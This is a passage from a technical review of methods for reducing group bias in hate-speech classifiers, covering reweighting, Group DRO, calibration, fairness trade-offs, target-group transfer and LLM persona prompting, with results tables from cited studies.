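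The developer first trains simple classifiers to estimate P(y | z) from the identity terms and length of the text. Each comment's estimate comes from a classifier that was not trained on that comment. The developer then calculates the weights and uses them to train the final classifier.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues used simple template sentences about 50 groups to test a classifier trained on Civil Comments. On these sentences, reweighting almost removed the disparity in over-flagging. The sum of the differences in false positive rate fell from 3.09 to 0.09, and the rates for "gay", "homosexual" and "lesbian" moved much closer to the average. Most of the disparity in missed toxicity remained. The sum of the differences in false negative rate fell only from 3.32 to 2.54, which chance could explain.

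The derivation assumes that the extra toxicity in comments about a group is an artifact of how the dataset was built. If people do attack gay people more often than others, the weighted data no longer resembles the comments a site receives. In this test, weighting reduced AUC on ordinary comments only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.922.

### Group DRO

Weights based on group size ignore how difficult each group is. A small group can be easy to classify and a large one hard. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training, according to the loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give its objective as

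minimise, over all classifiers, the highest average loss of any group

A "group" here is usually a combination of group and label, such as harmless comments about Muslims. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight q.
2. Take examples from a group and calculate their loss L.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(ηL), where η sets how fast weights change, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
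4. Update the classifier, using the group's weight to scale the size of the update, and return to step 2.

If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.6 and 0.2, one round with η = 1 changes the weights to 0.60 and 0.40. The classifier then learns more from the first group until that group's loss falls.

Group DRO can fail when a large neural network memorises the training data, because almost no loss remains in any group. Sagawa and colleagues found this with BERT on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another. Accuracy for the worst group was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with Group DRO. When they stopped training before BERT had memorised the examples, it was 66.0% with ordinary training and 77.7% with Group DRO, while average accuracy was 1.4 points lower with Group DRO. Weighting examples by group size did worse than ordinary training on the same task,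 apparently because it favoured the rarest group at the expense of the others.

The developer also has to choose which groups to use for mitigation. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, trained 306 models on four datasets, including Civil Comments, and varied the groups given to each mitigation method. Some choices led to worse results than no mitigation. They conclude that a disparity between groups is not enough reason to use those groups for mitigation. In a medical case that inspired their study, a model read chest X-rays better for one sex, and rebalancing by sex didn't help. The model was relying on visible chest drains and wires, which were more common in one sex.

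A similar mismatch is possible with hate speech. If a classifier misses hatred of women because much of it is insinuated, giving more weight to insinuation may help more than giving more weight to all hateful comments about women.

Group DRO limits the highest group loss but does not directly target equal error rates. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) applies it separately to toxic and harmless comments. The resulting method, FairDRO, targets the average of the largest gap in FPR and the largest gap in FNR between groups. It had a better trade-off between accuracy and this measure than the nine other methods tested on Civil Comments that mention ethnic groups. However, FairDRO can give the best-served group a negative weight, which rewards errors on that group, so a gap can shrink partly because the classifier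 treats that group worse.

Newer methods need less information about groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports higher worst-group accuracy than Group DRO on Civil Comments while using fewer group labels. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) finds that rescaling an ordinary model's scores after training can rival Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy, the usual measure in this research, does not show how accurate a classifier is for the other groups.

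### Adversarial training and attention penalties

Adversarial training, which Iftimie and Zinn used against dialect bias, can also keep a classifier from encoding which group a comment mentions. The adversary tries to guess the group, and the classifier learns to minimise

classification loss − λ × the adversary's loss

so it benefits when the adversary guesses badly. The number λ sets how much this matters.

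Completely hiding which group a comment mentions conflicts with accurate classification when some groups receive more abuse than others. In Civil Comments, comments that mention homosexual people are about twice as likely to be toxic as those that mention women. A perfect classifier would flag them about twice as often, so its flags alone would help the adversary guess the group. One solution is to compare toxic comments only with other toxic comments, and harmless comments only with other harmless ones. CFair, one of the four methods Alloula and colleagues tested, takes this approach.

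Attention is the set of weights a language model uses to combine information from different words. An attention penalty discourages large weights on identity terms such as "Muslim" or "gay". But a classifier needs the group's name to distinguish an attack on a protected group from the same words about a profession. It may also learn to rely on related words such as "mosque" instead. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, penalties on identity terms narrowed gaps in missed toxicity but could widen the racial gap in over-flagging.

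### Reweighting and Group DRO across eight groups

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) compared ordinary training, reweighting and Group DRO on the same data. Surana used each method to train DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments, with another 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. The reweighting used the first formula above, with a maximum weight of 50.

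Each cell in the table lists the values for ordinary training, reweighting and Group DRO, in that order. The error gap is the error rate for comments that mention the group minus the rate for comments that mention no group, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Group mentioned | Test comments | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Error gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 276 | 0.780 / 0.884 / 0.866 | 0.948 / 0.830 / 0.855 | 19.9 / 21.7 / 20.5 |
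| Black people | 146 | 0.764 / 0.822 / 0.839 | – | 16.7 / 22.8 / 14.7 |
| Muslims | 247 | 0.823 / 0.910 / 0.894 | – | 9.3 / 6.9 / 7.0 |
| Christians | 474 | 0.912 / 0.972 / 0.938 | 0.951 / 0.831 / 0.903 | 3.8 / 1.7 / 1.2 |
| Jewish people | 83 | 0.850 / 0.928 / 0.883 | – | 11.6 / – / – |
| Women | 566 | 0.880 / 0.940 / 0.892 | 0.954 / 0.852 / 0.926 | 3.6 / 4.1 / 3.8 |
| Men | 506 | 0.865 / 0.925 / 0.885 | 0.964 / 0.857 / 0.914 | 5.1 / 5.9 / 5.9 |
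| Gay and lesbian people | 129 | 0.801 / 0.917 / 0.896 | – | 16.5 / 12.6 / 13.7 |

Reweighting and group DRO both raised BPSN AUC for all eight groups, meaning that harmless comments about a group were less likely to score higher than toxic comments that mention no group. Reweighting helped gay and lesbian people most, with a gain of 0.116, and Black people least, with a gain of 0.058, but the gap between the best and worst group stayed at about 0.15. Group DRO reduced that gap to about 0.10, although its gains were smaller than reweighting's for most groups.

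BNSP AUC fell wherever Surana could measure it, so toxic comments about those groups became harder to tell from harmless background comments. Reweighting lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12, about twice the gain in BPSN AUC for Christians, women and men. Subgroup AUC did not change. The methods mostly lowered the scores of comments about a group relative to other comments, and did not help the classifier separate toxic from harmless comments within the group.

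Surana left out BNSP AUC for groups with fewer than 50 toxic test comments, which were Black people, Muslims, Jewish people, and gay and lesbian people. It is therefore unknown how much more abuse goes undetected against the groups that such methods usually aim to protect.

At the 0.5 threshold, reweighting narrowed the error gap for Muslims, Christians, and gay and lesbian people but widened it for the other four groups with results. The gap widened most for Black people, even though their BPSN AUC had improved. Both can happen because BPSN AUC measures ranking against toxic background comments, while the error gap counts false positives and false negatives at one threshold. However, the sample is small. A change of 6.1 points on 146 comments is about nine comments, and the change for Muslims is about six.

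Group DRO may also work better than Surana's version suggests. The method is meant to focus on the worst-served group, but comments that mention no group ended up with 83% of the weight, even after Surana reduced η from 0.01 to 0.001 to keep training stable. This may be because such comments appear in nearly every batch of training examples, and each appearance raises their weight.

### Calibration across groups

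The classifier with ordinary training had a low overall ECE of 1.3 percentage points, but this average mainly reflects the 91% of test comments that mentioned no group. Adding each group's published gap to the background value gives the following ECE for each group, in percentage points.

| Group mentioned | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.5 | 11.8 |
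| White people | 8.7 | 25.7 | 13.5 |
| Black people | 9.5 | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| Muslims | 7.1 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Christians | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Jewish people | 14.4 | 18.5 | 12.9 |
| Women | 3.9 | 9.4 | 12.5 |
| Men | 4.3 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Gay and lesbian people | 9.6 | 17.8 | 11.4 |

Surana writes that Group DRO eliminated the disparity in calibration, because no group's expected calibration error (ECE) differed clearly from the background's. It did so by making the scores less reliable for nearly everyone. ECE was lower than with ordinary training only for Jewish people, and that figure was calculated from 83 comments.

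Part of the disparity under ordinary training comes from sample size. ECE counts deviations in either direction as error, so chance can only add to it. Even with perfect scores, the observed toxic share in a band with a true share of 50% would be off by 12 points on average if the band held ten comments, and by about one point if it held 1,000. A group with 83 comments spread over 15 bands will therefore seem less well calibrated than a background of 18,217 comments. Sample size cannot explain why reweighting roughly tripled the ECE for white and Black people, since the test comments were the same.

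After reweighting in Surana's test, the average score of harmless comments about white people fell from 0.21 to 0.13, while a few scores became extreme. This looks more like overconfidence from memorising a small number of heavily weighted examples than the effect of a changed share of toxic comments in the weighted data. That change can also distort probabilities, but it should push scores up.

Extreme scores matter to sites that automatically remove comments scoring above a high threshold. With ordinary training, 0.5% of harmless comments about white people, 0.5% of those about Muslims and none about gay and lesbian people scored above 0.9. Reweighting raised these shares to 10.4%, 5.4% and 6.4%, and Group DRO raised them to 9.3%, 4.0% and 3.2%. One comment labelled harmless, "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks", went from 0.68 to 0.99 with reweighting. Both methods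 also gave some harmless comments scores above 0.99, which ordinary training never did. The highest share above 0.99, 4.3% for gay and lesbian people, amounts to about four comments.

### Temperature scaling and separate thresholds

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfidence after training. It divides the classifier's raw output z by a number T before turning it into a probability:

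p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves every score towards 0 or 1. The developer picks the T that makes the probabilities fit the validation data best. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order and moves none of them across 0.5, so it cannot change any AUC or any error rate at a threshold of 0.5. A single T also cannot correct groups whose scores are wrong in different ways.

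For all three of Surana's classifiers, the best temperature was exactly 1.0, so temperature scaling changed nothing. This is plausible for ordinary training, which was well calibrated overall, but more surprising for Group DRO, which had an overall expected calibration error of 13.4 points. Group DRO raised the scores of harmless comments, and dividing by the temperature cannot undo that shift.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise one error rate across groups. If the classifier flags too many harmless comments about Muslims, the site can require a higher score before it flags any comment about Muslims. The site then has to detect which group each comment mentions and decide what to do when a comment mentions two. The higher threshold also lets through more hate speech against Muslims.

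Surana chose thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 that minimised each group's error gap on the validation data. On the test data, the gap for white people barely changed, from 19.9 to 19.7 points. It narrowed slightly for Christians and men but widened from 9.3 to 11.2 for Muslims and from 3.6 to 4.7 for women. Surana attributes these results to harmless comments with extreme scores, but the test used the classifier with ordinary training, which gave almost no harmless comments such scores. A more likely reason, at least for white people, is that the classifier was poor at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones within the group (subgroup AUC 0.763). When the scores of harmless and toxic comments overlap that much, every threshold produces many errors. Thresholds chosen on small validation samples may also work less well on new data.

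### Subtracting a measured bias

A developer can also measure how much a group's name raises the score and subtract that amount. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) measured this with 333 HateCheck templates, each filled in turn with the names of seven groups. They subtracted the template's median score from each sentence's score, then averaged the differences for each group. If a model scores sentences about Muslims 0.13 too high, a score of 0.65 becomes 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, this correction has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.63 for texts about Muslims.

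They tested two open-source classifiers from 2021, HateBERT and ToxDect-roberta, along with Perspective's identity attack score and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024. All scored sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims too high and those about women and disabled people too low. ToxDect-roberta had the largest bias, scoring sentences about Black people 0.339 too high. Its developers had built it to reduce bias, using the relabelled tweets in African American English described earlier. They had targeted bias from dialect, swear words and group names, but a large bias from group names remained.

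Jin and colleagues then applied the correction to GPT-HateCheck, whose more varied sentences GPT-3.5 wrote. The table shows Perspective's results before and after.

| Targeted group | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| Disabled people | 0.55 → 0.75 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Immigrants | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.99 → 0.97 |
| Trans people | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Muslims | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.96 → 0.97 |
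| Gay people | 0.95 → 0.86 | 0.90 → 0.99 |
| Black people | 0.97 → 0.84 | 0.84 → 0.89 |

Average recall rose from 0.78 to 0.81, and the gap between the best and worst group shrank from 42 to 25 points. But Perspective went from missing 3% of the hatred against Black people to missing 16%. A larger share of its flags on texts about Black people were correct. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the site does with flagged texts.

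The correction also helped HateBERT detect hatred of women and disabled people, but it did almost nothing for ToxDect-roberta and Llama Guard 3. Their scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so a small adjustment rarely moved a score across the threshold. After the correction, ToxDect-roberta still caught 97% of the hatred against Muslims, but only 26% against women and 23% against disabled people. The larger Llama Guard needed the correction least, because it already caught at least 79% of the hatred against each group.

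The same study examined which texts classifiers get wrong. A language model scored each text for how warm and how competent it made the group appear, two dimensions psychologists use to describe stereotypes. The researchers then sorted the texts into ten clusters and found that accuracy was highest where warmth or competence was extreme, as in open contempt or clear praise, and lowest where both were mild, as in a faintly negative generalisation.

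The bias from the group's name explains the differences between groups better than mild stereotypes do, since correcting for that bias recovered many of the misses. The hateful texts about disabled people and women were, on average, the most extreme of the seven groups, mainly because they portrayed their targets as incompetent, but Perspective still missed them far more often than those about Muslims.

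Classifiers also misclassified negative emotion as hate. Of 523 harmless texts that expressed emotions such as anger or sadness, HateBERT classified 32% correctly, ToxDect-roberta 48%, Perspective 83% and the larger Llama Guard 94%. Many such texts are objections to hate speech.

These models are now old, but the performance of newer ones still varies by group. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports a 0.12 difference in AUC between the targeted groups with the highest and lowest scores, which is larger than the 0.08 difference between its two best Qwen 3 models.

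### Deferring uncertain comments to reviewers

A site can let the classifier decide only when its confidence is high and send the remaining comments to human reviewers. Confidence is usually the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the classifier's score, so scores of 0.05 and 0.95 have equal confidence. Coverage is the share of comments that the classifier decides. If errors occur mostly at low confidence, reducing coverage lowers the error rate.

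Deferring low-confidence cases to human reviewers can fail for a group if the classifier often makes high-confidence errors on comments about that group. Suppose it classifies 60 of 100 such comments correctly and 40 wrongly, and that 25 of the correct classifications but only 5 of the wrong ones are low-confidence. Deferring those 30 comments leaves 35 correct and 35 wrong, so the error rate rises from 40% on all the comments to 50% on those the classifier still handles.

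Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that deferral raised average accuracy on all five datasets but mostly helped groups whose accuracy was already high. On Civil Comments, where they grouped comments by label and by whether the comment mentioned Christianity, accuracy for the worst group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell as the classifier deferred more comments.

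Surana's results with ordinary training were similarly uneven.

| Coverage | Overall error rate | Error gap: white people | Muslims | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Deferring 30% of comments almost closed the gap for women and men and narrowed it for Muslims, but comments about white people still had an error rate more than 11 points above the background's. Many of those errors had high confidence scores, so they never reached a reviewer. At that rate of deferral, a site with a million comments a day would have to review 300,000 of them.

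With Group DRO, the error rate of Surana's classifier rose as it deferred more, when deferral should lower it. Jones and colleagues found that deferral improved accuracy for every group with Group DRO. Their models had similar accuracy and confidence patterns across groups, while Surana's had poor calibration and gave most of the weight to background comments. The results therefore probably differ because of how each study trained its models, not because Group DRO generally conflicts with deferral. Lower confidence still seems to be a common side effect of Group DRO. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO corrected many errors on minority groups in a simple test dataset but lowered confidence, and in one version reduced accuracy for the majority.

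The confidence that language models report has the same weakness, as *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found for missed hatred of women.

### Why the fairness criteria conflict

A moderator might want the FPR, the FNR and the positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flags that are correct) to be equal across groups. This is generally impossible if the proportion of posts that are hateful differs between groups.

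Let p be the share of texts about a group that are hateful. The classifier correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of all texts about the group and wrongly flags (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by 1 − p gives the formula that Chouldechova published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of software that predicts reoffending:

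FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different shares of hateful comments (p), their false positive rates (FPRs) must differ. The table shows two groups with 1,000 comments each.

| | 10% hateful | 40% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments flagged | 80 of 100 | 320 of 400 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 20 of 900 | 80 of 600 |
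| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 2.2% | 13.3% |

The classifier catches the same share of hateful comments about both groups, and the same share of its flags are correct. But it is six times as likely to flag a harmless comment about the second group as one about the first. If the site lowered the second group's FPR to 2.2% and kept its FNR at 20%, 96% of the flags for that group would be correct, compared with 80% for the first. In Civil Comments, 13.7% of comments about women and 28.4% of comments about homosexual people are toxic. At those rates, a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% for both groups would give FPRs of 3.2% for women and 7.9% for homosexual people.

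The conflict remains when each group has its own threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with calibrated scores and two groups in which 50% and 30% of cases are positive. With a common threshold of 0.5, the FPRs are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the FNRs are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 brings its FPR to 26.9% and its FNR to 26.6%, close to the first group's rates. But by the formula, only about 54% of the second group's flags are then correct, compared with 73% of the first group's.

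The conflict disappears if the same share of text about each group is hateful or the classifier makes no errors. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) shows that the conflict is also mild near those conditions if small differences are acceptable. With a PPV of 98% instead of 80%, the two FPRs in the table would be 0.2% and 1.1%. Identity-swap tests cannot reveal the conflict, because by design they have the same share of hateful sentences for every group.

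### Which criterion to put first

A site that removes comments automatically might reasonably look first at each group's FPR, because every false positive removes an acceptable comment. If people review each flag before the site acts, a false positive mainly takes up reviewers' time, so the site can prioritize the FNR. PPV then determines how much of the reviewers' work is wasted. If scores decide which comments reviewers see first, calibration also matters, because a score of 0.8 should mean the same probability of hate speech for every group.

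Researchers who use classifiers to compare how much hatred different groups receive need similar error rates across groups, or a correction for the differences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* warns that the classifiers it tested would understate how common misogyny is relative to other hatred.

Equal FPRs across groups can also mislead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out, in the context of courts, that the rate depends on how many easy cases there are. Suppose the group with 80 false positives among 600 harmless comments receives another 600 that are obviously harmless, and the classifier flags none of them. The group's FPR halves to 6.7%, but the site still removes the same 80 comments.

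Requiring equal error rates also rewards making results worse for the best-served group. A moderator could instead set a maximum error rate for every group. In the test by Jin and colleagues, Perspective's original scores exceed a 20% limit on the false negative rate for disabled people (45%), immigrants (42%) and women (38%). After the subtraction, the rates for these three groups are closer to the limit but still above it, at 25%, 31% and 22%, while the rate for Black people remains below it at 16%.

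## Fitting classifiers to particular groups

Most of the methods so far treat hate speech as one kind of language that a single classifier can learn and apply to every group. But people attack different groups with different words and stereotypes, so a classifier that works well for one group may fail for another. Developers can instead give a classifier separate parts for separate groups, tell a language model to judge text as a member of the targeted group would, or supply a written policy that names the groups to protect.

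### How well detection transfers between groups

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, used posts from four datasets to build a collection for each of ten groups, with 30% hateful posts in each. They trained DistilBERT on one collection at a time and tested it on all ten. F1 for hateful posts was often above 70% when the training and test posts concerned the same group, but often below 40% when they concerned different groups.

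How well classifiers transferred between groups depended mainly on the category a group belongs to. Classifiers trained on hatred based on race or religion did especially badly on hatred based on gender or sexuality. Those trained on racial hatred did less badly on religious hatred, and vice versa, perhaps because attackers often conflate Muslims with Arabs and attack Jews as both a religion and a race. A group's social power mattered less. Removing hatred of white people, Christians, men and other dominant groups significantly improved detection in two of seven datasets, but so did removing hatred of other groups that were about equally common.

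The most characteristic words in each collection suggest why transfer fails. They included "oven" and "gas" for hatred of Jews, "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. A classifier trained without antisemitic posts is unlikely to treat "oven" as a sign of hatred.

These figures may overstate the drop between groups. Yoder and colleagues duplicated some posts to enlarge the smaller collections, and they describe splitting the collections into training and test posts afterwards. If they worked in that order, some test posts also appeared in training, which would inflate the scores for matching groups.

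In *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022) used only HateXplain, which avoided differences between datasets. They trained a small neural network of an older type than BERT to label posts as normal, offensive or hateful. The table shows F1 averaged over the three labels.

| Training posts | Tested on race | Tested on religion | Tested on sexual orientation |
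|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Religion | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The network trained on posts about race did better on posts about religion and sexual orientation than the networks trained on those topics. Race had the most training posts and sexual orientation the fewest, so the amount of training data mattered more here than whether it covered the same topic as the test posts. Yoder and colleagues doubted that size had much effect on their own results, although their training collections ranged from 1,816 posts about Christians to 27,960 about women.

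Ludwig and colleagues then tried to improve detection for categories missing from the training labels. They created rephrased copies of posts by translating them into another language and back, and sampled the three labels equally. Average F1 rose for both familiar and new categories, but the gap between them grew from 3.3 to 3.8 points.

Unlabelled posts about the new category helped more. In one method, the classifier labels these posts, keeps the labels it is most confident about and trains again from scratch. It accepts more of its own labels each round. This raised average F1 on the new category from 0.475 to 0.498 and reduced the gap to 2.7 points. Adversarial training, which discouraged the network from encoding a post's category, reduced the gap to 2.1 points.

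Training a classifier on labels it produced itself can also reinforce its mistakes. When Ludwig and colleagues adapted the race classifier to religion this way, its F1 on religion fell from 0.52 to 0.51, and the phrase "hate jews" began to lower the estimated probability of hate speech.

Later work has produced modest gains. In *Tad*, Xi and Singh (2024) added a list of hateful words and a separate representation for each category, which raised F1 on unseen categories by 2.4% on average. Relying too heavily on the word list lowered performance for religion. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) still describes limited progress towards classifiers that work in unfamiliar domains, but its own language model, trained with instructions on many datasets, often matched or outperformed specialised classifiers.

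Transfer can be much better with more varied training data. *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* used 100,000 English tweets split equally across five domains. Training on other domains recovered, on average, about 96% of the performance achieved by training on the target domain. One of the domains was sports, so the result is not only about protected groups.

A new group can be hard for a classifier because the group's name is unfamiliar or because the insults aimed at it are unfamiliar. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) offers a way to separate these causes. Some of its tests combine new groups with familiar threats and insults, and others combine familiar groups with new threats and insults.

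### Classifiers with shared and group-specific parts

A separate classifier for each group could learn that group's particular insults, but it would have less training data and would have to learn common insults on its own. *Same Same, But Different* (Gupta, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead presents a single classifier with a shared layer that learns from all comments, followed by three branches for general toxicity, toxicity towards men and toxicity towards women.

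This design is a form of multi-task learning, in which one model learns several related tasks. Earlier versions needed each example to have a label for every task, so "I hate men" counted as toxic in the branch for men and harmless in the branch for women. The branch for women therefore learned from openly hateful language labeled harmless.

Conditional multi-task learning leaves the irrelevant label blank. Training works as follows:

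1. Every comment passes through the shared layer and all the branches.
2. The general branch calculates its loss on every comment. Each group's branch calculates its loss only on comments about that group.
3. These losses update the branches and the shared layer, so a comment about men can improve the shared layer without teaching the branch for women a false label.

Gupta, Lee and colleagues trained the classifier on 48,588 comments from Civil Comments about men, women or both. They compared it with the older multi-task design and with separate classifiers.

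| Method | Toxic comments caught: men / women | Harmless comments flagged: men / women |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 23.8% / 23.6% | 3.2% / 2.9% |
| Older multi-task design | 4.2% / 2.8% | 4.2% / 4.4% |
| Conditional multi-task design | 28.7% / 31.2% | 4.1% / 4.9% |

Blank labels prevented most of the damage that false labels did to the older design. The conditional design's advantage over separate classifiers is less clear. At these rates, it caught about 160 more toxic comments about women in the test set but also flagged about 260 more harmless ones. Lowering the separate classifiers' threshold from 0.5 might have produced a similar trade-off. Even the best method missed about 70% of the toxic comments about each group.

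Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, use group-specific parts for the opposite purpose, to remove information about the group that might mislead the classifier. A second network generates a filter for each group from the word embedding of its name, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. The network can therefore generate filters for groups absent from the training data, and Cheng and colleagues report that their method outperformed other methods on such groups in two datasets.

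### Detecting whom a post is about

A website has to identify which group a comment is about before it can use the right branch. Gupta, Lee and colleagues used human annotations for this, but new comments don't have any. The site therefore needs a second classifier to detect the group, and that classifier can also work better for some groups than others.

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, a study they updated in 2026, developed a training objective to even out these differences. Their classifier detects every group that a post is directed at or about, whether or not the post is toxic. The objective is to minimise

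sum of all groups' losses + λ × sum, over every pair of groups, of (difference between their losses)²

The number λ sets how heavily differences in loss between groups are penalized. Each group's loss gives equal total weight to posts that concern the group and to all other posts. If two groups have losses of 0.3 and 0.5, the pair adds 0.04λ to the total loss, which is λ times the squared difference. This penalty disappears if the second group's loss falls to 0.3, but also if the first group's rises to 0.5.

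The researchers tested the objective on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. About 22,000 of the posts concern Black people, compared with about 2,000 each for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates, the share of posts about a group that the classifier detected and the share of other posts that it correctly left out.

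| Group | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 86.9% | 83.9% |
| Middle Eastern people | 84.9% | 83.4% |
| Latino people | 81.1% | 83.5% |
| Asian people | 80.3% | 83.2% |
| White people | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| Pacific Islanders | 67.9% | 78.3% |
| Native Americans | 65.0% | 79.0% |

The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups fell from 21.9 to 5.5 points, mostly through large gains for the two smallest groups. On HateXplain, the gap fell from 11.0 to 5.2 points, but mostly because balanced accuracy fell by 4.3 points for Asian people, the best-served group. It rose by only 1.5 points for Hispanic people, who had been worst off, and the average barely changed.

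Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease chose equal accuracy across groups over equal FPR and FNR because mistaking a post about Latinos for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse. They prove that the two goals conflict when more posts are about some groups than others. For example, if half the posts are about one group and a tenth are about another, an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 20% for both groups give an accuracy of 75% for the first and 71% for the second. Their experiments use balanced accuracy, which this conflict does not affect and which would be 75% for both groups.

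Two groups can have the same balanced accuracy even if the classifier often misses posts about one and often assigns posts to the other by mistake. With the penalty, the classifier detected 68% of the posts about each group, averaged over the seven groups, up from 58%. Many posts would therefore never reach the branch designed for their group. The researchers did not test how these errors affect toxicity detection.

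### Telling a language model to judge as a group member

A developer can adapt a language model to a group without training it, by adding a persona to the prompt. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested whether a model detects hatred better when told it belongs to the targeted group. The idea comes from the finding in social psychology that people tend to notice hostility towards their own group more readily than hostility towards other groups.

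The simple version gives the model an identity, such as a Muslim data annotator. In the detailed version, the system extracts keywords from the text, looks up related Wikipedia articles and uses them to write a character with beliefs and experiences. The model then judges the text as that character.

The researchers used 1,200 ToxiGen texts, about 200 for each of six groups, and compared a member of the targeted group with an outsider. The outsider was white for texts about Black people and Mexicans, Catholic for those about Muslims and Jews, straight for those about LGBTQ+ people, and a man for those about women. Each cell in the table gives Gemini 2.0 Flash's FPR and FNR in percent.

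| Targeted group | No persona | Simple, member | Simple, outsider | Detailed, member | Detailed, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 8.3 / 33.3 | 5.5 / 42.2 | 4.6 / 44.4 | 12.0 / 26.7 | 11.1 / 17.8 |
| Mexicans | 3.1 / 62.1 | 3.1 / 69.9 | 3.1 / 72.8 | 4.3 / 46.9 | 2.1 / 45.9 |
| Muslims | 5.1 / 47.8 | 5.1 / 58.6 | 4.0 / 61.3 | 6.1 / 59.5 | 2.0 / 70.2 |
| Jewish people | 17.4 / 49.5 | 8.6 / 60.2 | 9.7 / 60.2 | 16.1 / 51.6 | 12.0 / 62.4 |
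| LGBTQ+ people | 2.8 / 59.6 | 1.9 / 64.9 | 1.0 / 74.5 | 6.7 / 37.2 | 22.8 / 31.9 |
| Women | 3.5 / 45.7 | 1.8 / 59.8 | 1.8 / 68.5 | 5.3 / 31.5 | 3.5 / 50.0 |

With simple personas, the model missed less hatred when it posed as a member of the targeted group than as an outsider, except for Jewish people, where the two tied. The difference was about nine points for women and ten for LGBTQ+ people, but only two or three texts for Black people, Mexicans and Muslims. But the model missed the least hatred of every group, and had the highest F1, without a persona. Gajewska and colleagues write that results without a persona typically fell between those of members and outsiders, but their table contradicts this.

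Compared with no persona, the detailed member persona missed less hatred of women, LGBTQ+ people, Mexicans and Black people, but missed about 12 points more of the hatred of Muslims. The gap in false negative rate between the best- and worst-protected groups grew from 29 to 33 points. Member personas also no longer consistently outperformed non-member personas. The white persona missed less hatred of Black people than the Black persona did. The straight persona missed less hatred of LGBTQ+ people than the member persona did, but wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the harmless texts about them.

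With GPT-4.1 mini, the false negative rates for the two kinds of detailed persona differed by at most about five points. With either one, the model missed 79% of the hate speech against Jewish people.

### Consulting simulated community members

In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) give the simulated member an advisory role. The system has two kinds of agent, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

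1. A moderator agent receives a text and the name of the targeted group. It labels the text hateful, not hateful or unsure, and decides whether it needs advice.
2. If it does, the system retrieves Wikipedia articles about the group and the text's subject, and uses them to create a community agent.
3. The community agent assesses the text, and the moderator combines this assessment with its own to reach a decision.

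The researchers tested the system on 100 ToxiGen texts for each of six groups. They compared it with the same model prompted in three ways: with a plain request, with examples, and with a request to reason step by step. They also tested the moderator without community agents. The table shows the true positive rate, the share of hateful texts that each version caught.

| Targeted group | Plain request | With examples | Step by step | Moderator alone | With community agents |
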